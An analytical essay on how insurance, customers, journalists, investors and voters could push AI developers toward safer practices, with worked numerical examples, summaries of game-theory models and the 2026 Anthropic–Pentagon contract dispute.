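Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $25 million. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $400 billion to lose.

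The richest developers can pay damages for a good deal of harm. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. It could pay for a $20 billion disaster out of its own funds, but a trillion-dollar disaster would cost far more than it could pay. It has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and those suppliers might compete with victims for its money.

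Insurance helps most with losses between these extremes. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the start-up faces only $20 million of it because it can't lose more than it is worth. A precaution that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would save the start-up only $10 million, so it wouldn't pay for the precaution. An insurer that covered the whole $5 billion would save $50 million, and could offer a discount large enough to persuade the start-up.

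But the start-up has no reason to buy that policy, because the premium would have to be at least $100 million and the policy would protect the company from an expected loss of only $20 million. This is Weil's main argument for making insurance compulsory.

### Light bulbs and crash tests

Insurers have paid for safety work on new technologies before. In 1894, fire insurers backed what became Underwriters Laboratories because electricity was starting fires in buildings they had insured. The laboratory studied the hazards, wrote standards and certified products, including light bulbs.

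Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. The institute rated how well cars protected people in a crash and lobbied for airbags. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit it with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. That figure is weak evidence of the institute's effect, since it covers more than half a century before the institute existed.

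The institute's more recent work, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, may be closer to what AI needs. Pedestrians don't choose the car and can't reward its manufacturer for protecting them. Patients in a hospital that a criminal attacks with AI are in the same position. Drivers' insurers care about pedestrian safety because they pay when a driver hits someone, and nearly every American state requires drivers to have that insurance.

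Both organisations also produced a public good, and enough insurers paid for it. The largest insurers may have gained enough to justify the cost, as in Olson's account of small groups. The AI insurance market will need to grow a lot before any one company is in that position.

### Do insurers really reduce risk?

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who study insurance, argued in 2022 that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. They see most of what insurers do as limiting the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. The monitoring system in the first example fits their argument. The developer would have bought it without insurance, stopped wanting it once insured, and wanted it again when the insurer offered a discount. The discount only brought the risk back to its level before insurance.

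Insurers can also make things worse. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists complaints by Abraham, Schwarcz and other critics that some insurers charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information that could be used against them in court.

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the most worrying precedent for AI. A 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of improving their customers' security. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance the criminals. Some insurers provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. It took more than 20 years for cyber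 insurers to improve, but Trout says that they now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain protections, such as a second step when logging in.

The argument for insurers also has some merit. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that regulators have no special advantage in finding out how companies behave, and that nobody pays them by results. An insurer earns more if it judges the risk correctly.

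Trout tries to settle the dispute by comparing insurance with what would happen without it. Insurance can at best do no harm if a company already faces the full cost of its accidents, but otherwise an insurer can improve on the company's behaviour. For example, a homeowner may not pay for a fireproof wall that mostly protects the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street would gain from every wall. Trout thinks AI developers are like the homeowner because they could go bankrupt before paying for a disaster, they are racing one another, and their rivals benefit from their safety research. He also suspects that founders of young companies are too optimistic about rare dangers.

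The insurer must then have the means and the motive to act on this. Trout concludes that insurance would do the most good if one specialised insurer covered a few leading developers, and only for catastrophes that harm people who are not their customers. Customers already press a company to fix ordinary faults, so an insurer adds less there. He would require developers to buy this cover and would not let them use a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent company, to meet the requirement. A captive is not independent, and its parent bears the loss from any claim it pays.

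He did this research with funding from other organisations before he joined AIUC. His framework is more useful than another list of successes and failures. It also doesn't favour AIUC's main business, broad cover for routine risks, which he expects to do less good.

The framework still requires insurers to price disasters that have never happened. Trout's best evidence that they can is from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers had estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. The insurers were much closer. This example is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI, because nuclear plants change slowly and a leading AI model may be out of date within a year.

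### The market in 2026

Most existing business policies don't mention AI, and courts and insurers generally treat them as covering it. But in 2026, more than 60 American insurers filed for permission to exclude AI from their policies. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, CSIS reports, citing the news site The Information. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose cover for a lawsuit because the person suing alleged that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

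Insurers may also struggle to pay AI claims because so many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay out $10 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year. It would get more than 20 less than once in 500 years, so a reserve of $200 million would nearly always be enough. If all 1,000 customers use one model and a fault in it affects them all at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs 50 times as much in reserve to cover the year when the fault occurs.

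Some insurers have started to sell policies written for AI:

| Insurer | What it covers | Most it will pay one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | AI that performs worse than an agreed target | Not given by CSIS |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false statements and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents | $50 million |
| Testudo, since January 2026 | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | Not given by CSIS |

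These policies mostly cover businesses that use or sell AI tools. They could make products such as customer-service chatbots more reliable, and they give some testers and auditors paid work. By Trout's reasoning, they will do less to prevent catastrophes, since businesses that buy faulty tools already have good reason to complain.

Leading AI developers can't get nearly as much insurance as they might need. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks in 2025, although Semafor notes that accounts of the figure differ. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright lawsuit over books, which involved no physical injuries, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

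Anthropic made the same point to prospective shareholders in October, writing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also warned that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has also said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for companies that build the leading models. His agreement is useful because companies selling shares tend to list every risk they can think of.

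It seems premature to call insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in America, as CSIS does. AIG, one of the insurers that filed an exclusion, says it has no current plans to use it, and Eastland describes businesses adopting AI rapidly. The next round of renewals will show how many insurers apply the exclusions they have permission to use.

Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. This is compatible with Abraham's doubts about safety, because insurers may sell plenty of AI cover without making anyone much safer.

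### Compulsory cover

Weil would require leading developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. The government would set the amount and make sure insurers could pay claims. Insurers would decide how to measure the danger, and could hire the same specialists that a verification organization would. Developers would get no legal immunity in return. Weil thinks Congress could add the requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

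Weil's plan depends on somebody selling the insurance. If the government required $10 billion of cover while insurers offered only a few hundred million, developers would have to stop work or, more likely, the government would lower the requirement. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. This is fair if the price is high because the developer is dangerous, but less so if nobody will sell the cover to even the most careful company. The government would also need some idea of how dangerous developers are before it could set a sensible minimum.

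Competition could push premiums too low for rare disasters. If a disaster happens on average once in 200 years, an insurer that ignores it has only about a 5% chance of seeing it happen within ten years, and can undercut more careful rivals until it does. Weil expects insurers to price likely harms well but admits that in the most extreme cases they would have little more at stake than an auditor, because they would go bankrupt too. He would therefore make them disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

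### An insurer owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose that developers form a mutual insurer, an insurance company owned by the firms it insures. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that lawsuits are a poor substitute because most end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. All three have ties to AIUC, which Kvist and Dattani co-founded, and would presumably benefit from a larger AI insurance market.

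Suppose the five members of a mutual insurer share all losses equally, and one of them causes a $10 billion disaster. Each member pays $2 billion, so sharing losses gives each one a financial reason to check that the others are careful. But the member that caused the disaster also pays only $2 billion instead of $10 billion, so the mutual makes its members less careful unless they watch one another closely.

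Trout thinks mutuals have the best record of any type of insurer at combining oversight with reliable cover. American nuclear operators use one for some of their risks. He argues that a mutual would be independent enough because no single member would control its board. He also argues that insurers are already exempt from much of US competition law. The exemption could make it easier for rivals to agree on safety standards, which Amodei has described as legally difficult without government support. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

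A mutual would bring in outsiders as employees, but its owners would all be developers, who might still agree on cheap standards over strict ones. A rich developer also has little need to join, since it can insure itself. Trout's answer is to threaten that if developers don't form a mutual, the government could require them to buy cover for catastrophes and more or less force insurers to provide it jointly. He expects this to cost developers more than a mutual would and lead to a more hostile relationship.

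### Better information for insurers

CSIS wants governments to help ordinary insurers return to the market. It proposes four steps:

1. Build a national database of AI incidents, so that insurers can learn how often things go wrong and what they cost.
2. Have state and federal officials agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, and make insurers state whether each type of policy covers AI.
3. Prepare a scheme in which the government pays for part of a catastrophe, but only after insurers and developers have paid their share.
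4. License independent verification organizations and speed up work on the standards they check.

The database seems the most useful of these. American pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of anonymous reports of near misses each year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS proposes offering companies similar protection for reporting, and having Congress require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, also want regulators to require incident data. FLARE-AI gives testers a common form for reporting flaws, but insurers also need to know how much each failure cost.

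The second step would reveal gaps in insurance cover. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. A business whose policy doesn't mention AI could also learn from a court ruling that it isn't covered.

CSIS mainly aims to help American businesses adopt AI faster, and safer AI is partly a means to that. Fathom, which campaigns for the fourth step, sponsored the research. Neither fact makes the proposals wrong, but cheaper insurance could increase total harm if it leads businesses to use much more AI that is only slightly safer.

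Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) make a smaller proposal in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. They propose asking insurers each year to estimate their losses from an imaginary AI catastrophe, as the US terrorism insurance programme already does for terrorist attacks. The Treasury describes each imaginary attack in detail. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud-computing company. Taking part is compulsory for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond.

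This would be a cheap way to involve outsiders. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, and an estimated 700 or more insurers took part in 2017, so the government spends at most about $10,000 on each. The insurers also have to spend staff time on the exercise. An AI version would require hundreds of companies to think about AI disasters, and might reveal precautions that someone could take immediately.

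The exercise would give insurers only half of what they need to set a premium, because it estimates how much damage a disaster would do but not how likely it is. An insurer that learns a disaster would cost $240 billion, as one exercise about nuclear plants estimated, still doesn't know whether to charge for a chance of one in 100 or one in 100,000. For the same reason, the exercise probably couldn't calm exaggerated fears as well as Carpenter and colleagues hope. They also acknowledge that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, which would make their cost much harder to estimate than that of an attack on one city.

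| Proposal | What draws outsiders in | Who pays for a large loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's compulsory insurance | Developers must buy cover | Insurers, up to the required amount | Insurers may not offer enough |
| Trout, Kvist and Dattani's mutual | Paid work inspecting members | All its members | The developers own it |
| CSIS's four steps | Better data and a limit on insurers' losses | Insurers, then developers, then the government | Cheaper cover may encourage riskier use |
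| Carpenter and colleagues' exercise | A legal duty to take part | Nobody, since it only estimates losses | Doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is |

Weil's plan and the exercise would work well together, because insurers forced to think about disasters would be better prepared to cover them. The exercise could start first, since it doesn't require anyone to sell a policy.

### Losses that nobody can insure

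COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No group of insurers could pay for an AI disaster on that scale, and most of the proposals above leave losses that large to parties other than insurers.

One option is to make every leading developer pay when any of them causes a catastrophe. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this shared residual liability and suggests that developers would monitor one another and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have. Suppose ten developers are each worth $50 billion, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $1 trillion loss. Under ordinary liability, each faces an expected annual loss of $50 million from its own mistakes, since it can pay no more than it is worth. Under shared liability, each would also face an expected annual loss of $450 million from its rivals' mistakes. This would not increase a developer's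 incentive to take precautions in its own work, so the scheme would work only if developers could see enough of one another's work to object to it.

The government could also pay for losses above a certain size. Under American nuclear law, each operator has its own insurance, all operators contribute after a serious accident at any of them, and the government provides a backstop to both layers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes three similar layers for AI. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, cited by CSIS, suggests about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Even $30 billion would cover only 3% of a trillion-dollar loss, so the public would pay for nearly all of it. If the government promises to pay without charging developers for the risk, it subsidizes dangerous work.

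Trout (2024) would avoid the subsidy by having the government charge developers directly, with riskier developers paying more. Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to participate. The government would then have to judge how dangerous each developer was, which Weil wants to leave to insurers.

Investors could supply some of the money through catastrophe bonds. Buyers of these bonds receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds for AI disasters, on which a developer would pay more interest if an independent index rated its safety practices poorly. On a $1 billion bond, the maximum surcharge of four percentage points would cost a developer $40 million a year. Investors would hand over the money in advance, so victims' compensation wouldn't depend on whether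 an insurer could pay. But developers would have a strong interest in good ratings, and someone would have to keep those ratings from becoming inflated, as many credit ratings were before the 2008 financial crisis.

None of these schemes can deal with human extinction or a disaster so bad that courts and governments stop working. Nobody would be left to pay or collect damages, so a penalty has to come before the disaster. Weil proposes that when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe, courts should make it pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did.

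The developer in the trillion-dollar example creates $1 billion of expected harm a year and faces only $50 million of it, which leaves $950 million. If it has a 10% chance each year of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit, a penalty of $9.5 billion each time would cover the rest. If the chance is only 1%, the penalty would have to be $95 billion, which is more than the company is worth. Weil's idea therefore works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes and people outside the company hear about them. A developer that might owe billions for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, so this kind of liability would depend on compulsory incident reports, employees willing to speak up, and testers with enough access to notice near misses.

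## Customers, investors, the press and voters

Customers, investors, journalists and voters can put pressure on a careless AI developer by withholding business, capital, good publicity or political support. To do this, they need to know enough about what developers have done to tell careless ones from careful ones. They also need a reason to make the effort.

Telling developers apart means sparing the careful ones as well as punishing the others. Outside pressure gives a developer a financial reason to be safe if

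(*d* − *e*) × *L* > *K*

Safety work pays for itself when (*d* − *e*)*L* > *K*, where *d* is the chance that outsiders abandon an unsafe developer, *e* is the chance that they mistakenly abandon a safe one, *L* is the value of their support, and *K* is the extra cost of safety. Suppose a group of customers is worth £1 million to a developer, and safety work costs £200,000. If the customers leave 70% of unsafe developers and 40% of safe ones, being safe is worth £300,000, which is more than the work costs. If they leave 55% and 45%, being safe is worth only £100,000, and the work loses money. People who boycott every AI company hurt them all but give none of them a reason to be safer, because they abandon safe and unsafe developers alike.

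### Users who rely on regulators

Most users can't test a model themselves, but they may know whether a regulator does its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models what happens if users act on that knowledge, using evolutionary game theory, as Bova and colleagues did for auditors. In the model, users choose whether to adopt AI, developers choose whether to pay for safety, and regulators choose whether to pay for proper enforcement.

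In one of their numerical examples, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs 0.5. An effective regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever a user adopts AI, and enforcement costs it 0.5. The user gains 4 from a safe product and less from an unsafe one, which may even harm the user.

If users ignore what the regulator does, the regulator gets the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it skips enforcement and saves the 0.5 that enforcing would cost. Developers then don't expect to be fined, however large the official fine is. Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch has the same flaw as paying bounties to auditors. Once developers become safe, enforcement lapses, and unsafe products then return.

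Suppose users adopt AI only when the regulator has a record of enforcing the rules. The regulator earns 3.5 by enforcing them and nothing otherwise. A developer facing that regulator earns 3.5 if it is safe and 2.5 if it isn't. Self-interest is therefore enough to make the regulator enforce the rules and the developer follow them. But if enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing the rules, so it stops. These users then mostly go without AI, including some who would have been better off with an unsafe product than with none.

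The result depends on regulators needing users' trust to get funding, but most government regulators are funded whether or not the public trusts them. A private verification body would come closer to meeting this condition, since its certificate is worth little if customers don't trust it, though developers pay its fees. The result also depends on users being willing to refuse a useful product. Many people who find a chatbot helpful would probably use it even if they distrusted its regulator.

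### Journalists who inform users

Users need some way to learn which regulators are effective. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth group, commentators, who are journalists and other opinion leaders that advise users. A commentator can pay to investigate and always be right, or save the money and guess. Correct recommendations improve the commentator's reputation, and wrong ones damage it.

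If a guess is wrong half the time, investigating is worth half the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. With a reward of 4 and a penalty of 1, it is worth 2.5. A commentator will therefore investigate if the effort required is 0.5 on the same scale, but not if it is 5. With the same penalty, the reward would have to exceed 9 to justify an effort of 5.

Balabanova and colleagues used a model to compare commentators who investigate developers with commentators who investigate regulators. When commentators investigate developers, an unsafe developer sells nothing and a safe one earns 3.5, so no fine is necessary. When they investigate regulators, users learn only whether the regulator is effective, and an unsafe developer still earns 2.5 after its fine. Reporting on developers is the stronger incentive in the model because a lost sale costs more than the fine. It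 also leads regulators to stop enforcing the rules, which would leave users unprotected if the reporting later stopped.

The researchers also had AI models play the four roles. The models playing commentators investigated when the reputational reward was large enough, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence about journalists, because each model played a single round and its instructions listed the payoffs.

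A real newsroom may get very little of that reward. It can spend months on an investigation that competitors summarise within an hour, and readers who benefit from safer AI don't have to subscribe. Good reporting is a public good too, so a newsroom that cares only about revenue will do less of it than users would want.

### When the reporting is unreliable

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development without a regulator and allows for errors in the reporting. Users can follow a good news source, which costs something and is usually right, or a bad one, which is free and no better than tossing a coin. They can also adopt every AI product or none.

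The developer earns 0.4 from each user who adopts its product and pays 0.1 to make the product safe. If all users follow a source that is right 90% of the time, a safe developer reaches 90% of them and earns 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.26. An unsafe one reaches the 10% whom the source misinforms and earns 0.04. At 60% accuracy, the safe developer earns 0.14 and the unsafe one earns 0.16. The safe developer earns more only if the source is right more than 62.5% of the time. If safety costs 0.2, that threshold rises to 75%.

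Users also have to find the reporting worth its price. In one version of the model, they gain 0.4 from adopting a safe product, lose 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one and get 0 if they adopt nothing. They pay 0.05 for reporting that is 90% accurate.

| Share of developers that are safe | Follow good reporting | Adopt everything | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.04 | −0.56 | Adopt nothing |
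| 50% | 0.09 | −0.20 | Follow good reporting |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.34 | Adopt everything |

On these numbers, users pay for good reporting only when about 30% to 88% of developers are safe. They give up on AI if fewer are safe, and stop reading and trust every developer if more are. In that second case, an unsafe developer earns 0.4 and a safe one 0.3, so unsafe products spread until the reporting is worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues often found such cycles where safe development and adoption were common.

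The outcome also depends on the starting point. In one run that began with half of the developers safe, good conduct kept returning. In another that began with 45% safe, it collapsed permanently. Across more than a million starting points, 38.6% ended with every developer unsafe and nobody using AI. Good conduct also broke down when the reporting cost users more than about 0.35 or safety cost developers more than about 0.25. In simulations of smaller groups, where players sometimes try something new at random, the groups could escape the bad outcome.

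The model leaves out bias, which may matter more than ordinary error. A news source that distrusts every AI company, or admires them all, will treat safe and unsafe developers alike even if its reporters work hard. Real users also hear from many sources, some of which contradict each other.

### Users who check for themselves

Users can also learn from experience. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer over many rounds, and treats trust as checking less often. Checking takes time or money, but a user who checks can leave after one bad experience.

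For example, a developer might earn 4 a round from each user, with safety costing 1 and no fine for skipping it. Over ten rounds, an unsafe developer earns an average of 0.4 a round from each user who checks and leaves, and 4 from each user who never checks. A safe developer earns 3 from either kind of user. Being unsafe is therefore more profitable only if more than about 72% of users never check, so if at least 28% do check, they protect everyone else. But they have little reason to keep checking while every developer is safe, because the effort is wasted.

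If the fine for unsafe AI were larger than the cost of making it safe, the developer would choose safety even if users never checked. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires both such a penalty and users who are able to check at least occasionally. They recommend making checks easy, which publishing test results openly could do.

The same group of researchers, led by The Anh Han of Teesside University, wrote all of these papers, so they support one another less than independent studies would. Nobody has tested their predictions on real users and developers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists as open questions whether users' choices slow risky AI races or speed them up, and how scandals change developers' incentives.

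### A boycott that changed a contract

The best recent test began in late February 2026, when contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed. Anthropic had wanted the contract to forbid the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that choose targets without direct human oversight. The Trump administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and hours later OpenAI agreed to its own deal with the Pentagon.

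After OpenAI's deal with the US military, Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) reported that users were switching to Anthropic's chatbot, and Computing's *OpenAI scrambles to limit damage from US military deal* reported a 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls. The share of users who uninstalled the app may still have been small. If 1 in 1,000 normally deleted it each day, a 295% rise would bring that to about 4 in 1,000.

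Within days OpenAI was renegotiating the deal, which Altman admitted had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the new terms would bar intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and would cover data that the government buys commercially, such as phone locations. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon would need a separate contract change to use the systems at all. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had agreed to the changes but that nobody had formally signed them.

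Public pressure very probably contributed to OpenAI's concession, but it is hard to say how much, because many of the company's own employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and researchers who leave are harder to replace than subscribers. The concession was also limited. Legal experts questioned whether the new terms were enforceable, and the surveillance language did not cover autonomous weapons.

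The boycott may have done little harm to OpenAI. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, said that its active users stayed roughly flat just afterwards while Anthropic's rose sharply, because the dispute drew new people to AI assistants in general (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum*, 2026). ChatGPT's share of the app market had also been falling well before the deal, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later (Oreskovic, 2026), so any later decline may have had other causes.

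In surveys by Epoch AI, a research group, the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. The upward trend is barely statistically significant, and it wouldn't be under a stricter test that accounted for the other chatbots in the survey. The first survey took place after the boycott began, so the surveys don't measure how many people used Claude before it.

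If OpenAI gave in without losing many users, it may have feared for its reputation or its staff, or expected worse to come. That would help outsiders, since making a credible threat takes much less effort than sustaining a long boycott. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because two rivals had publicly given different answers to the same question in the same week. Users could tell them apart without reading a technical report, whereas few people could say which of the two monitors its models better.

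### What press coverage has changed

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give three earlier examples of companies changing course after bad publicity. Google adjusted its AI search answers in 2024 after one recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. Apple apologised in 2019 and began asking users' permission after the *Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to recordings from its voice assistant. OpenAI removed contract terms that had stopped departing employees from criticising the company after a Vox investigation in 2024.

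The three examples are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often press coverage works. In each, the public could understand the problem from a one-sentence description, and the company could fix it fairly cheaply. A report that a developer's tests for dangerous behaviour are too weak is harder to explain, and acting on it might delay a product by months.

The OpenAI case probably matters most for safety, because it made later reporting easier. A former employee who can speak freely may save a journalist weeks of work, which corresponds to a lower cost of investigation in the media models.

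### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The same dispute shows that a powerful customer can push a developer to be less cautious. The Pentagon used its buying power to penalise Anthropic for restrictions that many people would call safety measures. Anthropic gained subscribers by refusing to drop them but lost government business.

Two courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was legal. In August a judge in California found that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That ruling was still in effect in September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in a separate case by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that Claude's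 built-in restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

Even if Anthropic eventually wins, other developers can learn from this that limiting how their models are used may mean months in court against one of their largest potential customers, while a rival signs the contract.

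### Safety terms in government contracts

Another part of the same government has written safety duties into its contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued standard terms for AI purchases that took effect on 19 October 2026. They cover chatbots, AI agents and office software with AI features. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes several that bear on safety:

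- The supplier must tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful.
- The government may run its own automated tests for safety, truthfulness and bias.
- The government may stop using the model at any time.

The supplier must also report a material violation of the terms within 72 hours, and the terms override its own conditions of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

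These terms directly address the problem of telling safe conduct from unsafe. A customer would otherwise struggle to notice that a supplier had weakened a safeguard, and the terms require the supplier, which already knows, to report it. But the notice can come up to a week after the change, and the supplier initially decides whether a change is large enough to report. The terms are mainly meant to protect government data. They also apply only to what the government buys, so they don't cover models that a developer uses internally.

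Industry shaped the final version. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to a draft. GSA then dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" and capped what a supplier owes for removing its system after a termination at 25% of the order. It also strengthened the right to stop using a model, which in the June draft had lasted only until the supplier fixed the problem.

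Private companies could copy the terms. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends this for contract renewals but warns that a private buyer shouldn't assume it has GSA's bargaining power. It is worth a developer spending £2 million a year on a safeguard to keep a contract that brings in £8 million of profit. A small firm that brings in £20,000 can't insist on the safeguard alone, and more than 100 such firms would have to demand it before it was worth the cost. Standard wording helps because each firm can paste in the same paragraph without organising a campaign. Some large customers already ask AI suppliers for proof of insurance, and to get it suppliers have to meet the insurer's requirements too.

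The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* calls purchasing the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector. That seems right for agencies' own use of AI. GSA's terms are too new to have a record of changing developers' behaviour, and GSA can withdraw them until it completes a formal rule.

### Investors

An investor can refuse to fund a developer, demand a higher return for the risk, or vote for safer practices. Which of these it wants to do depends on what else it owns. For example, a developer worth $500 billion might be able to spend $500 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points. The disaster would wipe out the developer and take $2 trillion off the value of other companies. The precaution would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $250 million, so it would not be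 worth the cost to an investor that owns shares only in the developer. It would be worth the cost to an investor that owns the same percentage of every affected company, because it would reduce their combined expected loss by $1.25 billion.

A fund that owns 1% of the developer and nothing else would pay $5 million for the precaution through its shares and save an expected $2.5 million, so it should vote no. A pension fund that also owns 1% of the other companies should vote yes, because it would save a further $10 million. Neither calculation includes harm to people who own no shares.

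This makes large, diversified funds the most promising investors for safety, but they also gain from the AI boom. Axios linked roughly 40% of the US stock market to that boom, so a precaution that slowed the whole industry could cost these funds far more than $5 million. Investors in individual developers also care about speed. Oreskovic wrote that ChatGPT's shrinking lead could complicate OpenAI's reported plans to go public.

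Small shareholders usually press a company by putting a proposal to a vote. In the United States, most of these proposals are only advisory, and a founder with special voting shares, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can defeat them however other shareholders vote. Ordinary investors have no vote in a developer that hasn't yet sold shares to the public.

Selling shares forces a developer to disclose more. In its filings, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders about AI catastrophes that its insurance might not cover. In an amended filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI speeding up AI progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so false statements there carry more legal risk than they would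 in a blog post.

If a company discloses that its AI speeds up AI research, a safety researcher will see a warning sign, but an investor may see a reason to buy shares. Disclosure helps only if the people who receive it stand to lose from the danger it describes.

Amodei announced the six-week training delay 20 days after that filing, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The prospect of new shareholders evidently didn't prevent this short delay, but there is no sign that investors asked for it.

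### Voters

Experts rate the public as highly exposed to AI risks. Its members can have some influence as voters without buying a product or owning a share.

American voters are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared. In one of them, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

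A politician needs to know how many of the people who want slower AI development would change their vote over it. If 64% want slower development but vote on other issues, a candidate can safely ignore them, but a candidate in a close district can't ignore 3% who would switch sides over AI. Polling people only on their opinion doesn't separate the two groups.

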